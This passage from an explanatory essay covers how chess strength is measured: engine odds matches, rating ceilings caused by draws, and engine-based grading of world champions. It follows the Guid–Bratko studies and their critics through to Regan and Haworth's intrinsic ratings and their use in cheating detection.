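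Results since then have depended greatly on how long the humans had to think. Awonder Liang, another grandmaster, lost six games and drew four with three minutes a game plus two seconds a move. The overall score in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) implies that Liang won one and drew three of the slower games. In January 2025 Joel Benjamin beat the knight-odds version at classical time limits, with two wins, one loss and five draws. Fabiano Caruana, then second in the world, lost to it 8.5–0.5 in blitz the day after that match ended. Kaufman reported both scores in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). Kaufman also recounts in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura lost a blitz match at knight odds 14–2 and another at rook odds 9.5–4.5.

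Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives the clearest measure of the effect of thinking time. In November 2025, Leela played 31 classical games against players with an average FIDE rating of 2166, who each had an extra rook. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, for a performance rating of 2321. In blitz games at the same odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50, its performance rating was 2909. Leela moved at blitz speed in Jerusalem too, so most of the 588-point difference presumably came from the extra time the humans had.

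Even within the Jerusalem event, Leela's rating depended on its opponents. It performed at 2417 against the titled players, almost 100 points above its overall rating. Leela allows early draws by repetition when the opening goes badly, and weaker players accepted them while stronger ones played on. Many of the players were also in their teens or early twenties, so their official ratings may have lagged behind their real strength.

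The choice of rating scale can matter as much as the choice of opponents. In the 2026 challenge, international masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games against an engine that gave up its queen for a knight, at three minutes plus one second a move. The Leela Chess Zero project converted the results into four performance ratings: 2582 for FIDE blitz, 2614 for FIDE classical, 2860 for Lichess blitz and 3036 for Chess.com blitz. Only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong made a plus score, 20–14, although other players rated above these levels had tried. Results from open play need even more care than those from organised events. In *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, one user who played more than a thousand games caused a spike in the figures for one rating band.

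A player who consistently wins after giving up a piece is the stronger player, so odds games can settle whether an engine is stronger than a human. They are much less useful for measuring the difference in strength. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a player rated about 2600 would break even with its knight-odds version at classical time limits. Adding Kaufman's 1,000 points for the knight gives a full-strength rating of 3600, but a value of 800 or 1,200 points would be about as defensible. Odds games can also rank engines in the wrong order, since an engine specialized for odds games may beat more humans than one that is stronger from the normal starting position.

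### Draws and the ceiling

Chess ratings may have an upper limit. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If today's best engines can already draw some games against a perfect opponent, that opponent can't score 100% against them, so its rating has a ceiling.

Suppose an engine rated *R* draws a share *d* of its games against perfect play and loses the rest. Its expected score is *d*/2. Regan's argument is that no opponent can earn a rating above *R* + *x* by playing this engine, where *x* is the gap at which the formula gives the weaker side *d*/2:

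1 / (1 + 10^(*x*/400)) = *d*/2, so *x* = 400 × log₁₀(2/*d* − 1)

With *d* = 20%, the engine scores 10%, and *x* is 400 × log₁₀(9), or about 382 points.

| Games the engine draws | Its score | Ceiling above the engine's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 636 points |
| 10% | 5% | 512 points |
| 20% | 10% | 382 points |
| 30% | 15% | 301 points |
| 50% | 25% | 191 points |
| 80% | 40% | 70 points |

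In *Truth From Zero?*, Regan guessed that a top engine of 2017 could score at least 10–15% against any strategy, and put the ceiling on ratings at 3500 to 3600. The formula gives the same range if we start from TCEC's rating of 3226 for Stockfish. The post also describes this assumption as drawing two or three games in 20, but that is a score of only 5–7.5%, which would put the ceiling at about 3660 to 3740. Starting from CCRL's higher ratings would raise the ceiling by roughly another 200 points.

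The guess about draws is hard to check because no perfect opponent exists. Peter Gerdes, commenting on the post, argued that a perfect player with unlimited computing power could steer an engine towards positions where it was likely to go wrong. If such a player could win nearly every game, *d* would be close to zero and the ceiling would be far higher. In Regan's version of the argument, the engine chooses at random between moves of nearly equal value, so that an opponent can't prepare for its exact replies. Regan replied that the argument would fail if some program scored over 90% against such an engine. AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, had scored 64% against Stockfish, with 28 wins and 72 draws.

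Draws are much rarer in Go than in chess, so its rating scale can extend higher. That helps explain why AlphaGo Zero's measured lead over the best humans was more than 1,500 points while AlphaZero's lead in chess was under 700. The larger lead doesn't show that AI had mastered Go more thoroughly than chess.

Near the ceiling, ratings also stop distinguishing between engines that play quite differently. In *which engine is stronger?*, Schröder asked other chess programmers and enthusiasts to compare two imaginary engines that each play 1,000 games against the same opponent. The first wins 100, draws 900 and loses none. The second wins 200, draws 700 and loses 100. Both score 55%, which puts each 35 rating points above the opponent. Of the 25 people who voted, 16 preferred the first engine, 3 preferred the second and 6 saw no difference.

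H. G. Muller, a chess programmer, pointed out in the same discussion that the first engine's results are consistent with perfect play. If the openings were balanced, the second engine must have made losing mistakes in at least 10% of its games. But it was also better at getting its opponent to make mistakes, and it would have the better chance of winning a tournament. Muller suggested that predicting results at this level might require two numbers for each engine, one for strength and one for its tendency to draw. Two numbers might predict matches well, but they would no longer rank the engines in a single order.

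## Grading moves with an engine weaker than the players

It is hard to compare players from different eras by their game results. José Raúl Capablanca, world champion in the 1920s, died 21 years before Garry Kasparov was born, and any chain of opponents linking them spans decades in which the general standard of play rose. But records of both players' moves survive, so an engine can grade them by the same method. Guid and Bratko did this for 14 world champions in *Computer Analysis of Chess Champions*, using Crafty, a program weaker than many of those champions.

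### The 2006 study

The study used 1,397 games from world championship matches, with more than 37,000 positions. Grading began at move 12, because engines of the time evaluated openings poorly and later champions had more opening theory. Crafty searched each position 12 half-moves deep, or 13 in endgames, and then followed any captures until the position was quiet. Each player's score was the average deviation from Crafty's choices.

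Guid and Bratko left out moves where Crafty rated both its own choice and the move played as more than two pawns from equality. A player who is clearly winning often chooses a safe move over the best one, and a player who is clearly losing may gamble on a trap.

They fixed the search depth rather than the thinking time because an engine's evaluation of a winning position tends to rise as it searches deeper. *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving* (Guid, 2010) gives an example from a 1954 championship game between Mikhail Botvinnik and Vasily Smyslov. Botvinnik was winning and pushed a pawn, a move that Crafty rated higher than a tempting knight move at every depth from 7 to 17. But Crafty rated the pawn move 3.73 at depth 13 and the knight move 3.82 at depth 17. An analyst who compared those two numbers would have marked Botvinnik's good move as an error.

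Average deviation favours players who keep the position simple, since they have fewer chances to go wrong. To correct for this, Guid and Bratko estimated the difficulty of each position from Crafty's search. The estimate starts at zero, and whenever searching one half-move deeper changes Crafty's preferred move, they add the difference in evaluation between its new first and second choices. If Crafty switches at depth 5 to a move 0.3 pawns better than its second choice, and at depth 9 to one 0.5 pawns better, the difficulty is 0.8.

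They then calculated each champion's average error at each level of difficulty, and used these figures to estimate how everyone would have scored on the same mixture of positions. Suppose player A averages an error of 0.05 in easy positions and 0.30 in hard ones, while player B averages 0.04 and 0.25. B is better at both, but if 90% of A's positions are easy and only half of B's are, A has the lower overall average, 0.075 against 0.145. On a common mixture of 70% easy and 30% hard positions, B has the lower average, 0.103 against 0.125.

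| Champion | Average deviation | Average deviation at equal difficulty | Difficulty of positions faced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capablanca | 0.1008 | 0.1110 | 0.2750 |
| Kramnik | 0.1058 | 0.1053 | 0.3225 |
| Karpov | 0.1275 | 0.1286 | 0.3094 |
| Kasparov | 0.1292 | 0.1303 | 0.3193 |
| Spassky | 0.1334 | 0.1390 | 0.2946 |
| Petrosian | 0.1343 | 0.1361 | 0.2990 |
| Lasker | 0.1370 | 0.1384 | 0.3570 |
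| Fischer | 0.1383 | 0.1365 | 0.3797 |
| Alekhine | 0.1402 | 0.1387 | 0.3528 |
| Smyslov | 0.1403 | 0.1461 | 0.3075 |
| Tal | 0.1492 | 0.1462 | 0.4029 |
| Botvinnik | 0.1581 | 0.1577 | 0.3176 |
| Euwe | 0.1777 | 0.1745 | 0.3546 |
| Steinitz | 0.2300 | 0.2219 | 0.4102 |

Capablanca came first on the plain average, but he had the easiest positions. When difficulty was held equal, Vladimir Kramnik ranked above him. Max Euwe and Wilhelm Steinitz finished last on both measures.

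Champions who faced simpler positions tended to score better (the rank correlation, Spearman's rho, between the first and last columns of figures is about 0.6). But adjusting for difficulty, as Crafty measures it, removes only about a seventh of the gap between Capablanca and Steinitz. The measure treats a position as hard when Crafty keeps changing its choice of move, but those are also the positions where its grade for the player's move is least reliable, so some of the "errors" that champions made in them may be Crafty's.

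Guid and Bratko also correlated the difference between the two opponents' average errors in each game with the game's result. The correlation was 0.89, but this supports the grades less than it seems to. When White wins a game that was level, the evaluation must rise from about zero to a winning score, and average deviation attributes most of that rise to Black's mistakes. Almost any engine that recognizes a won position will therefore find larger errors in the loser's play. The correlation is good evidence that Crafty could tell who was winning, but little evidence that it could compare Capablanca's moves in 1921 with Kasparov's in 1985.

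### Riis's objection

The study reached a wide audience through the chess news site ChessBase. In *Computers choose*, published there, Guid and Bratko (2006) argued that Crafty's evaluations only had to be accurate on average, because small occasional errors would cancel out over so many positions.

Søren Riis, a computer scientist at Queen Mary University of London who had once played at about 2300, replied three days later. In *Computer analysis of world champions*, Riis (2006) argued that the method measured which champion played most like Crafty. If Crafty's errors depend on the type of position, they distort some players' scores more than others', and a larger sample does not remove the distortion.

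Riis asked what would happen if the method ranked chess programs. Crafty at depth 12 would come first by definition, since its moves would always match its own, and the ordinary version of Crafty would come close behind. Much stronger programs would often choose different moves. Riis expected these differences to become more frequent as strength increased, so that Crafty would tend to rank engines rated above 2700 in reverse order of strength.

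He also gave examples of strong moves that Crafty marked down:

- Bobby Fischer captured on h5 with his rook against Bent Larsen in Portorož. Crafty preferred a bishop capture and penalized Fischer by 0.41 pawns, although only Fischer's move led to a clear win.
- Kasparov moved a bishop to h6 against Nigel Short in Zurich in 2001. Riis called the move crushing and thought it might be the only winning one. Crafty penalized it by more than two pawns and did not include it among its 20 best moves.

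Riis found that Crafty sometimes marked Capablanca's moves down unfairly too, but found none that it completely misjudged.

Neither example comes from a world championship match, so neither affected the study's scores, but they show how large a single misjudgement can be. Kasparov's average deviation was 0.0284 pawns higher than Capablanca's, and one undeserved two-pawn penalty every 70 moves would account for the whole difference. To show that such penalties were that common, Riis would have needed more than two examples. He would have had to grade a random sample of both players' moves with a much stronger engine.

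Guid and Bratko's own figures partly test the claim about stronger programs. They had Crafty grade five leading programs in matches against top humans. The programs' average deviations ranged from 0.0617 for Deep Fritz, which played Kramnik in 2002, to 0.0904 for Fritz X3D, which played Kasparov in 2003. All five were better than Capablanca's 0.1008. Guid and Bratko took this as a sign that Crafty could recognize strong play. But programs may also resemble Crafty more than humans do, and Riis's explanation would then predict the same scores. With only four to eight games per program, against different opponents, the figures can't show whether Crafty ranked the five programs correctly.

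Figures from Guid's thesis support Riis's concern that the method can reward players for resembling the judge. In nearly level positions, Crafty's choice at depth 12 differed from its choice at depth 11 about 23% of the time. A version searching to depth 11 would therefore match the judge's move in about 77% of such positions. Kramnik had the highest match rate of any champion, at 59%. A ranking based only on matching moves would therefore place a slightly weaker copy of Crafty well above every world champion.

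Riis doubted that even a much stronger engine would settle the matter. In a drawn position, all the moves that keep the draw are equally good against a perfect opponent. Against a human, the best of them is the one most likely to provoke a mistake, and which move that is depends on the opponent. A champion who chooses such a move may raise his average deviation even though he improves his chance of winning.

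### Eleven depths and repeated samples

Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) tested whether Crafty's limited depth had determined the result. Searching much deeper would have taken too long, so they compared the rankings at shallower depths. They reasoned that if the order stayed the same from depth 2 to depth 12, it would probably also stay the same with a deeper search or a stronger engine.

Eight of the champions (Capablanca, Kramnik, Karpov, Kasparov, Petrosian, Botvinnik, Euwe and Steinitz) stayed in the same order at almost every search depth. The places of the other six, including Fischer and Mikhail Tal, varied more. Even searches of two or three half-moves ranked players reasonably well when their scores were far apart.

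The team also drew 100 random subsets of 500 positions from each champion's games and recalculated the scores at all 11 depths. Capablanca had the best score in 95% of the 1,100 combinations of subset and depth. These combinations are not independent, because the same positions recur at every depth and all the subsets come from the same games. Resampling can show whether a few unusual positions put Capablanca first, but not whether his championship matches were typical of his play or whether Crafty's errors favored his style.

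Guid separately tested which differences between champions' scores were too large to be chance. After a correction for the number of comparisons, the scores differed significantly in 48 of the 91 pairs among the 14 players. The test drew 30 samples of 50 positions from each player's games, which was cautious for Karpov and Botvinnik, who each had more than 5,000 positions. Fischer had only about 600, so drawing 1,500 from them makes his score look more certain than it was.

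Guid also looked for bias towards particular players. He took each champion's score at depth 12 as the best available estimate of his true performance, then measured how far the scores from shallower searches differed from it. The differences were about the same for every champion, which suggests that any bias Crafty has towards particular players is similar at shallow depths and at depth 12. The test does not show whether Crafty at depth 12 favours Capablanca. Guid explicitly assumes in his conclusion that it does not.

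### Stronger engines

Guid and Bratko (2011) next varied the engine, using Crafty, Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3. A Swedish list, based on tests of slightly different versions on the same hardware, rated Crafty at 2527, Shredder at 2827, Rybka 2 at 2923 and Rybka 3 at 3073. The range is almost 550 points, so if a strong judge were essential, the players' rankings should have changed a good deal between engines.

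The first comparison focused on Capablanca, Euwe and Steinitz, the champions whose scores stood out most. Guid and Bratko took at least 1,000 positions from each and more than 20,000 from the other champions as a control group. At every depth, Shredder and both versions of Rybka ranked Capablanca first, followed by the control group, Euwe and Steinitz. The scores differed considerably between programs, so a figure such as 0.13 pawns per move is meaningless without the engine and depth used.

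Rybka 3 then graded all 14 champions at depths from 2 to 10. Guid and Bratko report two notable changes from Crafty's ranking. Crafty had put Karpov ahead of Kasparov at every depth, and Rybka 3 reversed them. The two players were only 0.0017 pawns apart in the 2006 study, so neither order means much. Fischer also did considerably better with Rybka 3, so Guid and Bratko concluded that an engine's style may affect the rankings to a limited extent.

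A small change in search depth had already altered Fischer's rank. When Guid recalculated Crafty's scores at a depth of 12 half-moves throughout, instead of 13 in endgames, Fischer's average rose from 0.1383 to 0.1541 and he fell from eighth to eleventh. Over about 600 positions, that rise totals only nine or ten pawns, which a few large changes in evaluation could produce.

The choice of games also matters. Guid and Bratko discuss an analysis by Charles Sullivan, who graded 617,446 positions from the champions' whole careers and compared their best ten-year periods. His rankings differed somewhat from theirs. Sullivan also limited the engine by time rather than depth, so it's hard to say how much of the difference came from the games rather than the method.

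### What the independent-error model proves

Guid and Bratko answered their critics with the model from the first section, in which the judge credits a player whenever the two choose the same move. The player finds the best move with frequency *p* and the judge with frequency *q*, and *N* is the number of inferior moves.

Collecting the terms of the formula that contain *p* shows why the order survives:

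credited share = (1 − *q*)/*N* + *p* × [*q* − (1 − *q*)/*N*]

This is linear in *p*. With a 70% judge and ten inferior moves, it becomes 0.03 + 0.67*p*. A better player gets more credit as long as the term in square brackets is positive, which is true when *q* > 1/(*N* + 1), the threshold stated earlier.

A judge below that threshold ranks the players in reverse order. *Gentlemen, Stop Your Engines!* (Haworth, 2007) gives an extreme case, suggested by Ken McKinnon, in which every position offers one good move and one bad move, and the judge always confuses them. Then *q* is 0, *N* is 1 and the credited share is 1 − *p*, so the best player comes last.

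No serious engine is that bad overall, but it can be in particular kinds of position. Guid's thesis discusses fortresses, in which one side has extra material but can't break through. In one example, White can win with a slow plan, but the leading engines of the time all captured the queen immediately, which gave Black an unbreakable fortress. Such an engine would mark the winning plan as a mistake. A champion who often reached such positions could therefore be ranked too low, even if the engine met the overall threshold.

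In the model, a weak judge needs more positions than a perfect one to separate two players of similar strength. Suppose two champions find the best move 72% and 70% of the time. With the 70% judge, their credited shares differ by 1.34 percentage points, and each player must supply about 11,100 positions for that difference to equal two standard errors. With a perfect judge, each would need about 4,100. Both figures are well above the 600 or so positions available for Fischer.

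### What happens when errors are shared

Guid and Bratko's proof requires the judge and the players to make their mistakes independently. The following calculation, which is not from their papers, extends their model by dropping that condition.

Suppose a player makes the same move as the judge in a share *c* of positions, whether that move is good or bad, and plays independently in the rest. "Copying" is a convenient name for this, although the cause could be similar habits rather than imitation. If the player and the judge each find the best move 70% of the time, copying doesn't change the player's true accuracy. But every copied move earns credit, and the others earn it 49.9% of the time, as in the original model, so

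credited share = *c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.499

The independent 90% player earns 0.633. The two are level when

*c* = (0.633 − 0.499) / (1 − 0.499) = 0.267

A player who finds the best move 70% of the time therefore outranks an independent 90% player by copying the judge in more than about 27% of positions. To outrank an independent 80% player, the same player needs to copy the judge in only about 13% of positions.

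At the 27% level, mistakes shared by the copier and the judge account for somewhat more than half of the copier's extra credit. The rest comes from both finding the best move in the same positions more often than independent players would. An analyst who looked only for shared mistakes would miss that part.

Copying does not change the order if everyone does it equally. If both players copy the judge in 20% of positions, the gap between them shrinks by a fifth and the better player stays ahead. If the better player still copied in 20%, the weaker player would have to copy in about 41% to take the lead. This agrees with Guid's remark that a judge is trustworthy if it is equally unfair to everyone, though he says his work did not establish whether Crafty met that condition.

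Champions are much closer in skill than two players who find the best move 90% and 70% of the time. If they find it 72% and 70% of the time, the weaker one needs to copy the judge in only about 2.7% of positions to get the same score. A slight similarity in style to the judge is therefore enough to reverse the ranking of two close players, but is unlikely to reverse players who are far apart. Consistent with this, when Rybka 3 replaced Crafty as the judge, Karpov and Kasparov swapped places while Steinitz stayed last.

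These percentages illustrate the problem and do not estimate how much any champion resembled Crafty. The model only counts matching moves, whereas the real studies also considered how much worse each deviation was. Regan and colleagues describe the same problem using variance. If the player's and the engine's errors are both measured against a better engine, the variance of the difference between them is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. The covariance is zero if the errors are independent, but if they tend to coincide it is positive, and the player appears closer to the engine than his skill warrants. The same problem arises when AI models judge models similar to themselves.

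### Stability is weaker than validity

The later studies answered well one part of the criticism, that Crafty's rating was too low. Engines hundreds of points stronger put the players with the most distinctive scores in the same order, so Crafty's low rating does not by itself invalidate the ranking. Guid and Bratko were right that a judge need not be stronger than the players it ranks.

Agreement across depths and engines shows only that the ranking is stable, but a valid ranking must also reflect the players' skill. If average deviation favours players who avoid complications, it will favour them at depth 3 or 12 and with Crafty or Rybka. The comparisons changed the engine but kept the same criterion and mostly the same matches, so they couldn't reveal a fault in the criterion or the choice of matches.

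Haworth and Regan identified several ways the criterion could mislead. Haworth noted that a player gets full marks for a forced move, which takes no skill. The method also ignores most of the alternatives. Choosing the only bad move in a position with many good ones is stronger evidence of weak play than choosing the bad move in a position with one good move and one bad one, but the penalty is the same.

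The state of the game also affects the score. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) graded more than 150,000 games with Rybka 3 and found that average deviation grew as positions became more unbalanced, even near equality. It was also higher for players who were behind than for players ahead by the same amount. A champion who often had to defend worse positions would therefore score badly for reasons other than skill. Leaving out positions where one side leads by more than two pawns reduces this effect but does not remove it.

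Regan and colleagues argue that the 2006 ranking at depth 12 could not be considered definitive because many champions changed places as the depth changed, though they accept that the players at the extremes seemed established. They add that searching deeper may not produce a definitive ranking either, because an engine's evaluations do not necessarily settle on a final value. They raise a doubt about style similar to Riis's, that a quiet player is likely to score better than a tactician who deliberately steers the game into difficult positions. They also warn that developers may have trained an engine on a particular champion's games.

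Haworth suggests testing whether an engine is weaker than the player it judges by starting with a strong engine and reducing its search depth. At first, the player should look better, because the engine's strength is falling toward the player's. Once the engine is weaker than the player, the player should start to look worse, because the engine's growing errors are counted against the player. In the studies with Crafty, the champions' average deviations tended to rise as the search became shallower, so they looked worse. Haworth proposed the test for a different measure of skill, but the pattern suggests that many of the errors Crafty recorded were its own.

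Steinitz and Euwe came last with every engine that graded them, and also when Crafty's scores took difficulty into account, so they most likely played much worse in their championship matches than the other champions. Capablanca consistently ranks first on the plain average, but Kramnik overtakes him at equal difficulty, and the studies never ruled out that engines favour Capablanca's style. The order of most players in between is too uncertain to use.

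Testing whether an engine's grades are valid requires evidence from outside the engine, such as players' strength as shown by their results. Regan and Haworth provided such evidence when they calibrated ratings on move quality.

Other researchers avoided the problem of a weak judge by using a much stronger one. *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves* (Friedel, 2017) describes how Jean-Marc Alliot ran a strong engine on 640 processors to analyse over two million positions from 26,000 games of the world champions. Alliot used the results to predict scores between players of different eras, estimating, for example, that Magnus Carlsen would have beaten Smyslov by 57 to 43.

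A stronger engine makes fewer errors that a player might share, but it doesn't fix a poor measure of skill. *AI-powered mechanisms as judges* (2022), which applies Stockfish 16 to about 25,000 moves from championship matches, points out that players can lower their average loss per move by prolonging a drawn game. Someone who loses 4 pawns' worth of value over 40 moves averages 0.10 pawns per move. Another 40 faultless moves in a dead-drawn endgame would halve that average without showing any more skill. The study therefore uses the total loss, which those extra moves don't change.

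Players still score better on total loss by agreeing with the engine, which is not always how they win. According to *Game Intelligence* (2023), elite players all prepare with engines and already know many of the top recommended moves, which often lead to draws. A player who needs a win may therefore have good reason to choose a move the engine ranks lower.

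## Turning move quality into a rating, and where the scale runs out

In their 2011 paper, Regan and Haworth measured how move quality varied with Elo rating among players whose ratings were known from game results. An analyst can use that relationship in reverse to estimate a player's rating from moves alone. This estimate is called an intrinsic performance rating.

### Modelling a player who makes mistakes

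The Crafty studies used only the engine's first choice and the move played. Regan and Haworth had the engine Rybka 3 evaluate up to 50 legal moves in every position, at a depth of 13 half-moves. These evaluations show how hard each choice was. If one move is far better than the rest, most players will find it. If five moves are almost equally good, players should choose each about 20% of the time, so not playing the engine's first choice is little evidence of weakness.

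In a 1980 game against Jan Timman, the grandmaster Walter Browne agreed with the engine Stockfish on all 23 moves from move 18 to move 40, decades before any engine could have helped him. A simple count of matches, which ignores the alternatives to each move, would make his play look superhuman. But Haworth, Biswas and Regan report in *A Comparative Review of Skill Assessment* that the game was unusually forcing. Once the model takes the alternatives into account, Browne's agreement is less than half a standard deviation above its prediction.

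The second step scales the differences between moves. Players make larger errors in unbalanced positions, so Regan and Haworth give a pawn less weight the further the evaluation is from zero. The scaled difference δ between two moves is the integral of 1/(1 + |*x*|) from one evaluation to the other. A half-pawn error in a level position, from 0.00 to −0.50, counts as ln(1.5), or 0.405. A drop from +2.00 to +1.50 also loses half a pawn but counts as only ln(3/2.5), or 0.182.

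The third step is a model player who chooses moves at random, but prefers good ones. Two numbers describe this player's skill. Sensitivity, *s*, determines how small a difference the player can notice, and a lower value means finer judgement. Consistency, *c*, determines how reliably the player avoids moves that are clearly worse. Each move gets a weight

*y* = e^(−(δ/*s*)^*c*)

The best move has a weight of 1, and worse moves have weights closer to 0. If *p*₀ is the probability of the best move, the probability of move *i* is

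*pᵢ* = *p*₀^(1/*yᵢ*)

The probabilities must add up to 1, which determines *p*₀. Regan and Haworth also tried dividing each weight by the total, but the version with exponents fitted the games better.

The model also applies outside chess. *Time and Difficulty*, a set of slides from 2024, uses it for multiple-choice tests in which some wrong answers deserve partial credit. But the model always needs a source of values for the options, which in chess is the engine.

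### One position, two players

Suppose that a position offers three moves. Rybka evaluates A at 0.00, B at −0.10 and C at −0.50, so the scaled differences from the best move are 0, 0.095 and 0.405. For players rated 2700, Regan and Haworth's fitted values are *s* = 0.080 and *c* = 0.513. For move B, (0.095/0.080)^0.513 is about 1.09, which gives a weight of 0.335 and an exponent of 2.99. For move C the weight is 0.100 and the exponent 9.97. The probability of the best move therefore has to satisfy

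*p*₀ + *p*₀^2.99 + *p*₀^9.97 = 1

and the solution is about 0.67. For players rated 1600, the fitted values are *s* = 0.168 and *c* = 0.436. The exponents fall to 2.18 and 4.34, and *p*₀ falls to 0.59.

| Move | Evaluation | Scaled difference | Chance that a 2700 player chooses it | Chance that a 1600 player chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0 | 67% | 59% |
| B | −0.10 | 0.095 | 31% | 31% |
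| C | −0.50 | 0.405 | 2% | 10% |

Expected error is 0.037 for the 2700 player and 0.070 for the 1600 player. Nearly all of the difference comes from the bad move, which the 1600 player chooses five times as often. Both players choose the slightly inferior move equally often.

### Fitting the model to rated players

Regan and Haworth collected games in which both players were rated close to the same hundred-point mark (1600, 1700, up to 2700). They left out the first eight moves, repeated positions and positions where one side led by more than three pawns. They then fitted *s* and *c* to the moves at each rating level.

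The usual statistical method, maximum likelihood, chooses the values that make the observed moves most probable. Here it predicted both the average error and the rate of agreement with the engine poorly, which suggests that the formula describes human choices only approximately. Regan and Haworth instead laid the moves in each position end to end on a line from 0 to 1, best first, each as long as its predicted probability. In the example, a 2700 player's move A covers the line from 0 to 0.67, B covers 0.67 to 0.98, and C covers the rest. If the probabilities are right, the choices in many positions will spread evenly along the line, with 30% of them below 0.30 and half below 0.50. When a chosen move straddles one of these marks, the method divides it in proportion to its length on each side. The best *s* and *c* are those that bring the spread closest to even.

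These are the results for games from 2006 to 2009:

| Elo rating | Agreement with the engine's first choice | Average scaled error, in pawns |
|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 56.3% | 0.056 |
| 2600 | 54.2% | 0.064 |
| 2400 | 51.8% | 0.074 |
| 2200 | 48.3% | 0.092 |
| 2000 | 46.1% | 0.115 |
| 1900 | 45.0% | 0.125 |
| 1800 | 45.4% | 0.122 |
| 1600 | 42.9% | 0.137 |

Stronger players agreed with the engine more often and made smaller errors, apart from a small reversal between the 1800 and 1900 ratings. The players' ratings came from their game results, which provides the independent evidence that the Crafty studies lacked. The grades follow strength across large groups, each with at least 5,000 graded moves, but they may still be unfair to some individuals, because differences in style largely average out within a group.

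At the search depth used, the judge, Rybka 3, was no stronger than the best players it graded. It topped a leading engine list when it came out, but analysing more than 6,000 games took six to eight hours of processor time per game even at depth 13. Larry Kaufman, who helped design the program, thought it would play at about 2750 at depth 14, so Regan and Haworth put it at 2650 to 2700 at depth 13. No matches confirmed this informed guess, but it implies that a judge can still distinguish players at about its own level.

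The evidence is weaker at the top of the range. In games from 1991 to 1994, players rated 2700 agreed with Rybka on 54.9% of moves, and players rated 2600 agreed on 54.6%. *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (Regan, 2012) converted the two groups' moves into ratings of 2630 for the 2700 group and 2639 for the 2600 group. The 2700 group had fewer than 5,000 moves, so chance could explain its lower rating.

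### From moves to a rating

To rate a player, Regan first fits *s* and *c* to the player's own moves. He then applies those values to a fixed set of positions from the world championship events of 2005 to 2007 and calculates the average error that such a player would make there. Everyone thus faces the same positions, so a player whose own games were simple should gain no advantage. A straight line converts the average error (AE) into a rating:

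rating = 3571 − 15,413 × AE

An average error of 0.0572 gives a rating of 2689, and 0.0883 gives 2210. A player who always chose Rybka's move would be rated 3571. Regan considers this reasonable for perfect play, since the possibility of draws limits how high chess ratings can go.

Regan fitted the line to players rated 2200 to 2700, so outside that range it is an extrapolation. It underrates the group rated 2000, giving it an intrinsic rating of 1909. No human games could test the line far above 2800.

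Within the range, large samples give intrinsic ratings close to players' Elo ratings. The players in 21 elite tournaments up to January 2012 had an average Elo rating of 2760. Their almost 52,000 moves gave an intrinsic rating of 2742, with a margin of error of about 20 points. Single tournaments varied much more. The intrinsic rating for Bilbao 2010 was 115 points above its players' average Elo rating, and the rating for the 2011 event in São Paulo and Bilbao was 154 points below.

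A rating based on one player's moves in a single match has a wide margin of error. Bobby Fischer's 680 graded moves from the 1972 world championship gave a rating of 2650, with a 95% interval from 2434 to 2867, or about 217 points either way, after Regan widened it to allow for errors in the model. The match had 20 games, and the standard deviation in Elo's table implies a margin of about 127 points for a rating based on 20 results. Move quality was therefore the less precise measure here, despite the larger sample. The fivefold advantage that Regan, Haworth and Di Fatta estimated for grading moves is based on counting one decision as equally informative as one result, but most decisions reveal much less about a player's strength.

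The method is most useful where ratings based on results are unavailable. Paul Morphy, the best player of the 1850s, played before Elo ratings existed, but the method gives him a rating of 2344 for his 59 most important games. The method can also supplement game results. *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (2026) describes a system that feeds engine grades directly into rating updates so that a new player's rating can adjust faster.

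### Bunching near 3000

In a 2017 survey of computer chess, Regan applied the 2011 method to matches between people and programs and to several computer championships. For the last three championships in the table, he compared the winner with the next four finishers combined. The margins are two standard errors.

| World computer championship | Winner's intrinsic rating | Next four finishers |
|---|---|---|
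| 2011 (Junior) | 3065 ± 120 | 3035 ± 65 |
| 2013 (Junior) | 2995 ± 120 | 3095 ± 55 |
| 2015 (Jonny) | 2970 ± 110 | 3035 ± 50 |

In 2013 and 2015 the winner scored lower than the programs that finished behind it. The gaps of 100 and 65 points were smaller than the combined margins of error, about 132 and 121, so the table doesn't prove that the method reversed the order. A short tournament can also produce a lucky winner. Still, the method could not distinguish the winners from the other programs, and all six scores lie within 125 points of one another. Hydra, a machine built for chess, had already scored 3160 in 2005, when it decisively beat the grandmaster Michael Adams.

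Regan warned that Rybka at this depth "probably loses resolution before 3100" and that the ratings really measure similarity to Rybka 3. The second problem is serious because Rybka at depth 13, like Crafty in Riis's thought experiment, would get a perfect score if it judged its own moves. Its intrinsic rating would then be 3571, about 900 points above Regan and Haworth's estimate of its strength.

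The conversion formula also shows how a judge's errors can create a ceiling on ratings. If Rybka's misjudgements gave a perfect player an apparent average error of 0.03 pawns, the formula would rate that player at 3109. Programs approaching perfection would be rated just below that, and any program that chose moves much as Rybka does could be rated higher. The 0.03 figure is only an illustration, because nobody has measured Rybka's error against perfect play in ordinary positions.

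Matches between people and programs raise a similar doubt. Deep Fritz drew with Vladimir Kramnik in 2002, and Deep Junior and Fritz X3D each drew with Garry Kasparov in 2003. In all three matches the program got the higher intrinsic rating, by 170, 105 and 480 points. Deep Blue was rated 305 points above Kasparov in the 1996 match, which it lost 4–2. The error margins are too wide to conclude much from any one match, but all four differences favour the programs. Perhaps the programs played more accurately and the humans set harder problems, or perhaps Rybka's move choices were closer to those of other programs. Haworth and colleagues note that engines tend to make the same mistakes, which would inflate the programs' ratings.

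Regan concludes from the table that progress in computer chess flattens out over time. The table can't establish this near the top, because a judge that had reached its limit would produce the same pattern even if the programs kept improving. A tester can distinguish the two explanations by having the programs play each other. If newer versions keep beating older ones while their intrinsic ratings stay the same, the judge has reached its limit.

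Resemblance to an engine is a flawed measure of skill, but it helps arbiters detect players who are getting help from a computer. According to *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026), Regan's system is the standard tool for detecting cheating in chess, and FIDE uses it. The system predicts how often a player of a given rating should choose the engine's top move, then compares this with the actual count. If the prediction is 55% in each of 200 positions, the expected number of matches is 110, with a standard deviation of about 7. A player with 138 matches would be four standard deviations above expectation, which is roughly the threshold at which investigators flag a player.

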